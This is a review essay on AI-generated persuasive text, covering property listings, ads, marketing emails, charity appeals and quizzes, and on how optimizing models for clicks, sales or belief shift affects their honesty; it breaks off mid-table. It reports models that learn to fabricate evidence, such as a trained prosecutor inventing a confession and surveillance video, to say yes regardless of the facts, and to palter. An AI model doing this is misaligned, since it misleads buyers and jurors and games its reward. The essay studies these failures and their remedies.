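The full system had an advantage over the realtors because it knew each buyer's preferences. The version in the second row didn't know them, and its rating was still about 200 points higher than the realtors'. Wu and colleagues claim that the full system is the strongest overall and clearly ahead of both GPT-4o and the realtors, but they don't claim that each added module made a statistically significant difference.

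### 89% or 70%?

AI Realtor's Elo rating is 371 points higher than the human text's, which implies that it should win 89% of the time. Wu and colleagues report a win rate of 70%, which corresponds to a gap of only 147 points. They don't explain the discrepancy, so what follows is inference.

The two numbers are probably based on different comparisons. The 70% seems to come from comparing AI Realtor directly with the realtors, while an Elo rating depends on results against every opponent, including the deliberately dull text. Elo assumes that one rating per system can predict the result of every pairing. If AI Realtor beat the other models by a wider margin than it beat the realtors, its rating would overstate its lead over the realtors.

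Chance may have contributed too. The experiment had at least seven systems, and therefore at least 21 possible pairings, so splitting about 1,000 comparisons evenly would give each pairing fewer than 50. With 50 comparisons, a 70% win rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, which puts the upper end of the range at about 83%, still below 89%.

The Elo method may also exaggerate the gap between systems. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether AI Realtor was winning just by sounding fluent by having GPT-4o polish the realtors' descriptions for clarity and style. AI Realtor won 254 comparisons against the polished text, lost 51 and tied 31, a win rate of 83.3% without the ties, or 80% if a tie counts as half a win. The Elo ratings were 1168 and 832, which imply a win rate of 87%. Only two systems were compared, so no other opponent could have distorted the ratings.

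The direct win rate is the better number to quote because it doesn't depend on what else was being compared. In the second experiment, AI Realtor had a higher direct win rate against human text polished by GPT-4o than it had against the originals, which seems a little odd. The participants may have differed, or the polishing may have removed something readers liked. In either case, fluency is unlikely to be the whole reason for AI Realtor's success. But the polished text didn't use the buyers' preferences, so this result can't separate the effect of good feature selection from that of personalization.

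### Liking the text and wanting the home

People can prefer one description over another for reasons that have little to do with the home. One realtor had advertised a $450,000 penthouse in Lincoln Park entirely in capital letters, and a participant preferred AI Realtor's version because the capitals felt like "getting yelled at". Real buyers might well feel the same, but the choice doesn't show whether AI Realtor picked better selling points.

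Some participants may not have written their own reasons. The long comment praising the "rarity" of the Chicago condo's storage reads like a chatbot wrote it. It has headings such as "Language & Tone" and "Lifestyle & Surroundings", and it credits the winning description with a "huge bedroom suite" that the losing description also mentioned. Bonuses for detailed reasons gave participants a motive to use a chatbot, and the safeguards that Wu and colleagues list don't include a ban on AI tools. This suspicion rests on one comment, but if some participants let a chatbot pick the winner, the experiment partly measured chatbot output rather than human preferences.

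A bigger limitation is that raters choose between two descriptions of the same home, whereas buyers read one description each of many homes. Wu and colleagues also built a test into their website in which people see several listings, each with one description, and select the ones that interest them, but the published ratings come from the paired comparisons.

The experiment is good evidence that people prefer AI Realtor's writing, but nobody in it visited or bought a home. The writing might lead people to visit more homes, and testing that would require running the system on a live property website. Wu and colleagues also call for more real-world testing.

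### Can a model stand in for the buyer?

Collecting choices from human participants is slow and expensive, so Wu and colleagues tried replacing them with GPT-4o-mini. They showed the model a participant's first few choices and the written reasons for them, then asked it to predict the rest.

It was right 61.6% of the time, and did better than a coin toss for 79.2% of participants. A coin toss is a low bar, because in the pairs that compared AI Realtor with a human description, always predicting AI Realtor would have been right about 70% of the time without any information about the buyer.

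Wu and colleagues checked the model's mistakes by hand and found no clear pattern in 56.1% of them. Among the rest, the model was biased toward longer descriptions. Other mistakes are hard to attribute to the model, because some participants chose confidently while writing that they saw no real difference, or chose against the preferences they had given earlier.

The length bias is more serious than the random errors. A company could average out random errors by simulating thousands of buyers, but they would all share the bias, so the company would publish longer advertisements that real people don't want. Wu and colleagues conclude that simulated feedback may be useful for early diagnosis but isn't reliable enough to replace people.

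GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and current models may do much better. Researchers are now trying to predict the results of whole experiments this way, which should be easier than predicting one person's choice. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) used an off-the-shelf model and predicts that models built for a particular market will eventually beat general-purpose ones. Anyone relying on either kind would still need to check it against real buyers first.

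### What a click is worth

Online advertisers can test texts on the public instead of using a simulation. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some people one version and others another, then compares the results. Meta ran a very large A/B test on Facebook for AdLlama, a model that suggests variations on an advertiser's own text. A bookshop might enter a line inviting people to spend the weekend with a new book, then pick from several rewrites.

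Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta trained it. They started with old advertisements that had run with several texts but the same picture, title and target audience. Whichever text in a pair had the higher click rate counted as the better one. A scoring model learned from these pairs, and AdLlama then learned to write text that maximised:

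score − β × (distance from the original model) − α × (length)

The second term keeps the model from drifting too far from its earlier style, and the third is there because without it the model wrote texts that were too long. No term rewards accuracy.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate curated ads. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. Based on the published standard error, the true improvement could be anywhere between about 0.7% and 13%, so AdLlama probably helped, but the 6.7% figure is imprecise.

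The result doesn't show that AdLlama writes better than people, because both groups had an AI tool and could ignore it. Some of the extra clicks could also have come from the number of text variations rather than their quality. Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 variations, compared with 16.8 in the other group, and Meta's delivery system favours whichever variation performs best.

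Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are only a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear training signal. The limitations they discuss include creativity and whether the model follows an advertiser's instructions about tone, but not accuracy, and their main results include no check of whether the ads were true. The advertiser had to select each text before it ran, which gives some protection against false claims, but not if the advertiser is willing to exaggerate.

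Measuring persuasion by clicks also rewards drama. *From What Works to Why It Works* describes a model that learned to write headlines from A/B test results. After ordinary fine-tuning, the share of its headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. A click counts as a success even if the reader finds nothing shocking in the article.

Click records can mislead when they don't come from an experiment. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) gives the example of a news website that trains a model on how readers responded to past headlines. Time trends can affect both what the headlines are about and how many people click, so the model may learn to favor wording that was popular because of the news it described.

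### From clicks to purchases

Marketing emails have produced some of the biggest click gains. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment, *Causal Alignment* by Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra, in which emails from a fine-tuned model got 33% more clicks than emails by human experts. Wu and colleagues mention no accuracy check in their summary. *Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) reports three field experiments with a video game company and more than a million users. Revising emails with AI increased opens by up to 22% and clicks by up to 20%. The effects on customer retention were less consistent, so more clicks don't reliably mean that more customers stay.

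A trial that counted purchases found no advantage for AI-written text. Chicago Booth Review's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* describes how Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu tested daily emails from the online retailer Wine Access on about 27,500 customers. For two weeks, customers received newsletters by staff writers, AI drafts that a writer had reviewed, AI drafts that a writer had edited, or no newsletter.

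All three kinds of newsletter roughly doubled purchases compared with sending nothing, and customers responded to them about equally. The AI drafts were shorter and got readers to the "Buy Now" button sooner. The projected gain in profit came from their much lower production cost.

This design is stronger than most because it includes a group that received nothing. Comparison with that group showed that the emails worked very well, and who drafted them made little difference. Without that group, the trial would have seemed to find no effect. A writer looked over every AI draft, so the trial provides little evidence about how unreviewed drafts would perform.

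The largest sales experiments covered much more than advertising. According to *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a cross-border online retail platform added generative AI to seven parts of its business in 2023 and 2024 and tested the changes on millions of users and products. The effects on sales ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3% increase, depending on how good the company's existing practice was. Most of the gain came from more visitors buying something, not from larger orders.

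The 16.3% isn't a good measure of persuasive writing, because the seven uses included customer service and matching shoppers with products. A shopper who finds the right product faster may not have been persuaded of anything. The paper attributes the gains to shoppers spending less effort on searching, getting information and communicating. This is plausible, and would be good for buyers, but more flattering descriptions could also raise the conversion rate.

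The headline results of all these field trials are opens, clicks, sales or profits, not accuracy. Some companies restrict what a model may write. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025), for example, describes a prompt for GPT-4o mini with rules on prohibited wording. Such rules can block banned phrases, but they don't check whether permitted claims are true. By contrast, Wu and colleagues checked some of AI Realtor's facts but did not measure sales.

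### Ten cents for charity

Donation experiments are a compromise between the laboratory and the market. The money is real, even if there isn't much of it.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, gave each participant a ten-cent bonus to keep or to divide among six cancer charities. Each charity had a Twitter-style post. People wrote three of the posts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. Some posts were generic, some matched the participant's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some matched a very different sort of person. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, the human writers were 16 students with training in behavioural science. In the second, with 642 participants, they were 164 ordinary Americans competing for $10 prizes.

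| | Average given to the three GPT-4.5 posts | Average given to the three human posts |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 4.3 cents | 3.8 cents |
| Second experiment | 4.0 cents | 3.2 cents |

Both differences are statistically significant but smaller than a penny. They also concern how people divided the money, and every participant saw all six posts, so the experiments can't show whether better posts would increase total giving or just move it from one charity to another. A property website has the same problem, since a better description may only take visits away from other listings.

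Ratings tracked donations only loosely. The correlation between a post's persuasiveness rating and the money it received was 0.34 in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. For likes it was lower, at 0.26 and 0.31. In the second experiment, posts written for the reader's own group raised more money than generic ones, but readers didn't rate them as significantly more persuasive. A researcher who had collected only ratings would have concluded that this personalization didn't work.

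Caffier and colleagues told both the human writers and the model to avoid false claims. They measured donations, likes and ratings, but did not check whether either had followed this instruction.

A more recent experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found a much larger difference between AI and people, this time in conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to a charity. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude's effect was 21.3 pence per person, 14.7 pence more than the canvassers', which puts theirs at about 6.6 pence.

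The researchers told Claude to persuade only by giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. This strategy is close to grounded persuasion, at least in intention, and it did very well against professional canvassers. But canvassers usually work face to face, and they can't use most of their skills in a typed chat.

Despite these results, AI is not always more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons of the two and found practically no average difference (an effect size of 0.02, where 0.2 is usually considered small). Results varied with the model, the subject and whether there was a conversation. There were few studies, and they predate Claude Opus 4.6, so the average may well have changed since.

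### Choices with a right answer

None of the experiments above can show whether people chose well, because no charity or condo is the correct choice. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using a quiz. Participants answered ten two-option questions, on subjects such as trivia and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone and the rest chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

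For each question, chance decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful. Those who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Here is how the others did:

| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
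|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Overall, quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. By that measure, which is equivalent to a click rate or a sales figure, Claude was the better persuader. But the measure doesn't capture whether persuasion made people more accurate. As the table shows, Claude raised their accuracy by 12 points when it defended the correct answer and lowered it by 15 points when it defended an incorrect one.

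Claude's lead over the human persuaders was larger when it argued for wrong answers, but this may be partly an artefact. Liu and colleagues point out that people who already get 70% right have more room to get worse than to improve. In a follow-up, the model DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the humans from the first study, though it was better at steering people towards wrong answers. The researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so the comparison between DeepSeek and the humans is weaker.

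Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, while the human persuaders wrote 14. It also used more words like "absolutely" and "completely", which accounted for part of its advantage in an exploratory analysis. Sounding certain seems to help whether or not the claim is true, and none of the faithfulness checks used on housing advertisements would flag a word like "absolutely".

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each question. The decline came from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they became more suspicious and accepted 60.5% of its later recommendations, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no similar drop for human persuaders.

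A property website that publishes thousands of descriptions could lose its readers' trust in the same way. But the quiz takers grew suspicious after questions they were already confident about, so a false description would probably have this effect only if buyers could spot the error themselves.

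## What training for persuasion does to accuracy

A company that records which descriptions lead to clicks or sales can use those records to train a model to write new ones. Meta did this with AdLlama, whose reward had no term for accuracy. If only sales count toward the reward, a false claim that sells a home scores as high as a true one.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several versions of a text, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring versions more likely. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each version's score with the group's average. Suppose a model writes the four advertisements for the Chicago condo and 100 buyers read each one. The visit numbers here are invented.

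| Version | Visits | Compared with average | Score if a false claim costs 10 | Compared with new average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | −5 | 10 | −2.5 |
| Persuasive and grounded | 14 | −1 | 14 | +1.5 |
| "No rent" | 16 | +1 | 16 | +3.5 |
| False | 20 | +5 | 10 | −2.5 |

Training on visits alone would make the grounded advertisement less likely, even though it draws more visits than the plain one, because the false version raises the average. A penalty for false claims would fix this, but training would then favour the "no rent" version most.

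If buyers distrusted the false version and stayed away, training with the same reward would make it rarer. How much training damages accuracy therefore depends on what persuades the audience, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

### A shop full of simulated customers

El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to sell electronics listed on Amazon. Each model wrote competing pitches for 1,024 products, with an instruction to stay true to the product description. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers, each with a short biography. The customers saw only the pitches, wrote down their thoughts and chose which product to buy.

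El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the pitch that most customers chose, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what all 20 customers thought of both pitches, which might teach it which parts of a pitch worked. They then tested the models on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches for misrepresentation.

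| Model and method | Simulated win rate against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The 6.3% increase in sales and 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing in the paper's headline come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning increased sales by 6.3% and misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while text feedback increased them by 5.9% and 14.0%. The units also differ, because the sales figures are in percentage points above an even split, while 14.0% is a relative increase on a very low rate. In percentage points, text feedback raised Llama's win rate by 5.9 and its misrepresentation rate by 0.3, or about three more misleading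 pitches per thousand.

Even those three are doubtful. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and averaged the results. In two of the runs, Llama's rate was 2.54% both before training and after text feedback, so the whole increase in its average comes from the remaining run. Qwen's misrepresentation rose more clearly, from about 9 pitches to 15, but its sales hardly improved, so it is a poor example of misrepresentation raising sales.

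Better evidence comes from a repeat of the experiment with customers who had demographic profiles instead of biographies. Text feedback raised Llama's win rate by 7.1 points and its misrepresentation from 2.44% to 3.58%, and misrepresentation rose in all three runs of the check. Qwen's win rate rose by 7.8 points, but its misrepresentation barely changed. Training for sales seems to increase false claims in some cases, but a model can also learn to sell more without making more of them.

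The rates may be too low. The check tests whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimises unfair or deceptive conduct, which is only an indirect test of whether the pitch is false. Human reviewers agreed with it on 18 of 20 examples, but 20 examples are too few to estimate how many false pitches it misses among a thousand. It should catch, for example, a pitch for a watch case that the model wrote after text feedback. The pitch said the case was made of "soft and flexible silicone", but the product description doesn't mention the material. El and Zou call this misrepresentation, although it is strictly a fabrication.

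El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on people, showing 38 respondents pairs of pitches for 49 products and asking which made them more likely to buy. The respondents chose the pitch from the model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same as its simulated win rate. El and Zou treat each choice as independent, which overstates their certainty because the same people and products recur, but the result is probably real.

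The result is good evidence that simulated customers can teach a model to appeal to real ones, but not that the appeal came from deception. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would contain a misrepresentation, so unless the check misses most misrepresentations, the pitches people preferred were mostly honest.

### A prosecutor who invents evidence

False claims increased much more in a courtroom game from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind INTERACTOR. The game uses records of 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. A second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays a juror who can't see the list. The prosecutor argues for conviction over three rounds,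 and after each round the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty.

The fixed list plays the role of a property record, which lets the researchers count fabrications.

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 1,121 of the trials and kept 100 for testing. The reward was:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f

Here μ₀ is the juror's starting belief in guilt, μ₃ is the belief after the third round, and r_f is a bonus for writing in the correct format. Moving a juror from 0.1 to 0.9 earns the prosecutor 0.8, whether the evidence was real or made up.

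After 100 training steps, both models were far more persuasive. With a "stubborn" juror whose belief started at 0.1, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabrications also rose, from about one per game to more than six, even though the prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. Nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% of games when the model trained against a neutral juror whose belief started at 0.5.

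Some of the invented evidence was absurd. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the real evidence left the juror at 0.45 after the first round. The model's written reasoning then included a plan to supply the "missing link", and it produced a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from the public house where the men had met. The court's records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

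The simulated juror was instructed that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was "always true", so inventing evidence could hardly fail. A real juror might have asked about the camera. The experiment shows what training does when the audience believes everything, and a model that sells to sceptical people shouldn't be expected to fabricate at the same rate. Home buyers probably fall somewhere between these two audiences.

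To find out which methods the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues had a model look for 42 persuasion strategies in 8,800 games. They classed 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned ones were either distortive, such as fabrication, or coercive, such as telling the juror what probability to believe. Some cases are easier to win, and some prompts produce better arguments, so the researchers subtracted the average effects of both before calculating how strongly each strategy was associated with the juror's final belief.

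Training most increased misrepresentation, fabrication and dictating the juror's belief, which also had some of the strongest links with conviction. Logical argument and anchoring, which sets an initial reference point, were also positively linked with conviction. These links are correlations, and the strategies often appear together, so the results can't show how much a lie adds to an already good argument.

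The "aligned" list is also generous, since it includes time pressure, claims of scarcity, and appeals to guilt and fear, some of which Akbulut and colleagues counted as manipulative. The misaligned list doesn't cover withholding evidence that favours the defendant, so a prosecutor could mislead with true statements through all three rounds and get a clean score.

The models also fabricated more on tasks they had never trained on. On one of these, the house-showing task from Abdulhai and colleagues, both models made up substantially more claims across 211 versions of the house after their courtroom training than before it. The larger model made up more than twice as many. Training a model to be persuasive in one product category could therefore make it less accurate in others.

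### Does the model know it is making things up?

Wei and colleagues tried to find out whether the fabrications were lies or hallucinations. They collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training, then asked the model at each stage whether the claims were true. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, it was again the prosecutor in the middle of the trial, and a judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer.

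Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise, which fits the surveillance video. But on any fixed set of claims, the models became worse at recognising fabrications as training went on. They also made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor than when asked directly.

Wei and colleagues conclude that fabrication is sometimes a failure to recognise unsupported claims rather than deliberate deception. Answers to the direct questions support this fairly well. The courtroom version is harder to interpret, because a model trained to win convictions might lie again by answering "true" to protect its case. The higher error rate in that version could come from confusion, role-playing, or both.

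A different experiment points towards indifference. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, borrow their central term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. They divide it into four categories:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent language with no substance, such as praise for a red car's "style, charm, and adventure".
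- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "studies suggest our product may help".
- Paltering includes citing a fund's strong past returns while leaving out its high risks.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions with no evidence behind them.

In their main test, a model advises an online shopper on three products. The shopper wants a particular feature, such as 5G. The researchers either told the model that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or left this information out. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

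| What the model knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained model usually answered yes, whatever the product information showed. The "unknown" row matches the usual problem in a property listing, where the record doesn't mention a fireplace and the writer has to decide whether to add one. In that row, the model most often answered that the information was unknown before training, but did so less than 10% of the time afterwards.

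Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of replies getting the top rating. Shoppers rated the conversation before they could discover that the product lacked what they wanted, and a reward based on clicks has the same flaw.

Liang and colleagues also measured what the model "believed", using the probability it gave to each answer in a multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|

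where r is the correlation between those probabilities and what the model told the shopper. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely. (Systematic lying would also score near 0, because the claims would reliably be the opposite of the beliefs.) An index near 1 means that the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The researchers' reading is that the model didn't become confused about the truth so much as stop being committed to reporting it.

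That differs from what Wei and colleagues found, but both results may be right for their own models and tasks. Remembering what is in the record of a long trial is harder than remembering a short table of product features. A model that says yes to nearly everything will also tend to score high on the index, because its answers vary too little to correlate with anything. That is a kind of indifference, but it might be better described as a bias toward saying yes.

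Paltering became the most harmful category after training. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each category reduced the value shoppers got from their decisions. The loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims stayed about the same (0.58 before and 0.53 after).

These categories are blurry, though. Human raters hardly agreed on which texts contained them (agreement scores of 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect). The labels came from a language model that matched the majority of raters 70 to 90% of the time. The table is stronger evidence because the researchers knew which products had the feature. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the trained model used each kind of bullshit only about 8 to 10% more, so the shop may be an unusually bad case.

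### Which remedies survive training

The obvious remedy is to tell the model what it mustn't do. Wei and colleagues wrote definitions of all 42 strategies into the prompt and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. They also tried fine-tuning the models on 614 clean games before reinforcement learning began. Some models learned from their own clean games and others from those of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model. Finally, they added a penalty to the reward:

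r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f − 0.3 × (number of misaligned strategies used)

The table gives the reported reduction in misaligned strategies per game.

| Remedy | When measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | Before reinforcement learning | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Rules and the model's own clean games | Before reinforcement learning | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | Before reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 16.4% |
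| Rules and penalty | After 200 steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Rules, GPT-5.4-mini's clean games and penalty | After 200 steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

Without a penalty, the improvements in the first three rows faded once the models were trained for belief shift, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more accurate than the others. The models could still state the rules they were breaking. One model planned in its reasoning to reveal a letter from a lawyer's secretary, wrote "No false claims or misrepresentation", and then presented the letter, which it had invented.

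Abdulhai and colleagues had more success with clean examples, but they didn't then train that model for sales. The two findings are compatible, since a model can learn honesty from good examples and lose it in later training that rewards only results. A company that keeps updating its model on click data would need to keep the honesty signal in every round of training.

The penalty's effect lasted because the penalty was part of the training objective, but it also limited the gains in persuasion. Belief shift improved by 26 to 27% with the rules and the penalty, and by 31% and 48.5% when the models had also learned from GPT-5.4-mini. Judging from the averages, training for belief shift alone had improved it by about 76% and 132%, although those models started from a different prompt. Much of the lost persuasion presumably relied on fabricated evidence, which a grounded system shouldn't use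 anyway.

The reductions of 55 to 72% are probably too optimistic for advertising. Most of the drop was in coercive strategies, while distortive ones such as fabrication and misrepresentation were harder to remove. Advertisements rarely order buyers to believe something, so the distortive strategies matter most. The design of the penalty may be part of the reason they persist. The penalty is 0.3 for each type of strategy, however often the model uses it, so inventing five more witnesses after the first doesn't increase it. Penalizing each false claim would be a sensible alternative to try.

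The sailor's bag suggests that a model can persuade using mostly real evidence, though it is only one case. After training with the penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's examples, the smaller model argued the same case mostly from the recorded evidence: the clothes under the bed, the locked room, and the defendants' denials. The juror moved from 0.1 to 0.35 and then to 0.82, and voted to convict in the second round.

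Wei and colleagues added a second training objective in which the model judged whether claims were true, in the hope that models better at recognising fabrications would stop producing them. The examples included real evidence, paraphrases of it, copies with one detail changed, and the model's own fabrications. Detection became nearly perfect, but the number of misaligned strategies stayed almost the same. The penalty improved behaviour without much improving detection.

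This is a strong argument for keeping the checker separate from the writer. A model that can spot a fabrication may still write one, but a separate step can use that ability to reject the draft, as PersuaBot and INTERACTOR do.

### Does honesty cost sales?

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between honesty and sales. Llama-3.1-8B played a salesperson and was given a product's benefits and serious drawbacks. A simulated buyer, given a rumour about one drawback, asked it questions for three rounds. The salesperson had one of 20 personalities, ranging from someone who sells at all costs to someone who values long-term customers. One AI judge scored honesty from 1 to 10 by comparing the conversation with the facts. A second judge, without access to the facts, scored the product from 1 to 10, and this rating served as the sales score.

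The more honest salespeople generally had lower sales scores. This was almost inevitable, because the sales judge had no information beyond what the salesperson had said. One product was a cycling helmet that caused severe allergic reactions in more than 5% of users and had a fastener that failed more than 30% of the time. A salesperson who admitted these defects would rightly get a poor score.

The trade-off between honesty and sales could be improved. Huan and colleagues compared the model's internal activity when it was told to lie with its activity when it was told to tell the truth, and found a consistent difference. They then shifted the activity in the honest direction during conversations, a technique called steering. This usually reduced sales somewhat, but steered salespeople sold more than unsteered ones whose personality prompts made them equally honest. In the helmet conversation,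 steering raised honesty from 4 to 7 and the sales score from 3 to 4. The unsteered salesperson first promised that only "a tiny fraction" of customers had problems, then had to admit to severe reactions, which may have hurt sales more than candour from the start. The researchers didn't train any model on sales, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement would survive such training.

Training for results doesn't always make a model less honest. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model deceived at a rate of 51% before training, and rewarding it for business outcomes produced no clear increase. That may depend on how much training the model got, according to the paper. Combining the reward with fine-tuning aimed at honesty lowered the rate to 40%. Worryingly, fine-tuning on conversations graded for deception also made the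 model's lies more successful. In a control condition, they succeeded 76 to 77% of the time, up from 41%, whether the training had aimed at business or at honesty.

Abdulhai and colleagues got a similar null result. When they trained a model only to get buyers to a house showing, its success fell from 0.52 to 0.40 and its belief misalignment hardly changed, going from 0.42 to 0.44. Researchers are unlikely to learn much about how better persuasion affects honesty from training that fails to improve persuasion.

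### What would settle it

The models trained to succeed at El and Zou's sales task, the courtroom game and the online shop were all small. Wei and colleagues repeated part of their work on a 14-billion-parameter model and saw the same pattern, but today's leading models are far more capable. A more capable model might find honest arguments that a small one can't, or it might tell subtler lies. Wei and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics to get lower prices from suppliers. This suggests the behaviour isn't limited to weak models, although that test didn't involve training for persuasion.

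The simulated audiences are a bigger problem. Training rewards whatever persuades the simulated audience, and a juror that accepts Victorian surveillance footage is a poor substitute for a person. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers could use outside knowledge to penalise fabrications. Wei and colleagues also used the same model as juror, as judge of misaligned strategies and as the source of the penalty, so a prosecutor could learn that model's blind spots. Replacing the juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave similar results, which reduces this concern. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the judge's verdicts in 30 games, but none of those games came from the models that fabricated most.

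Honest persuasion also has a logical limit. A writer who may use any claim can always choose the honest text, so the best unrestricted text must earn at least as high a reward as the best honest one. The two tie only if lying doesn't increase the reward, which depends on when the reward arrives. A click comes before the buyer can discover a lie, while a refund request comes after. In earlier work, Liang and colleagues proposed training on ratings given with simulated hindsight, which would place the reward after the point where a lie could be discovered.

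A convincing test would train two copies of a capable model for sales with the same amount of computing. Only one copy would lose its reward for any unsupported claim and for any description that left readers with false beliefs about important facts. Without the second penalty, training might replace lies with paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Real customers would then spend their own money, people would check the claims, and the researchers would count only purchases that the customers kept and didn't regret.

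The test would have to be large, because a small one could miss a real difference. If the two copies were equally persuasive, researchers would need about 3,900 independent choices to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% error rate, that the honest one wins at least 48% of direct comparisons. El and Zou had 925 choices, which weren't independent.

It should also include products that are worse than customers expect. An honest description of a dark apartment with a high monthly fee should attract fewer visitors than a dishonest one. If it attracts just as many, the first thing to check is whether readers understood it.

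## Effects on opinions

Most of the experiments on training for persuasion used simulated audiences. Researchers who study political persuasion have tested thousands of real people, and some have also counted the persuaders' false claims. Their experiments did not involve choosing a home, but the results are the best evidence so far on how much a persuader gains by making false claims.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these studies, three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

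### Ten points compared with what?

Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then chatted with a model that had instructions to argue for the statement, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is

effect = average final rating with persuasion − average final rating in the control group

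People were assigned to the groups at random, so the groups started with similar opinions. Some people give a different answer the second time they are asked for no particular reason, but this happens in both groups and cancels out when they are compared. If the group that read the persuasive text finishes at an average of 62 and the control group at 52, the effect is 10 points. That could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that a fifth of them moved 50 and the rest didn't move.

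In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 10.5 points, while reading a 200-word message it had written moved them by 6.9. A housing advertisement is more like the message than the conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample, so their result probably deserves more weight.

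### What makes a model more persuasive

The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect and, where the study gives a figure, how it affected the share of accurate claims.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in the original training | +1.59 | |
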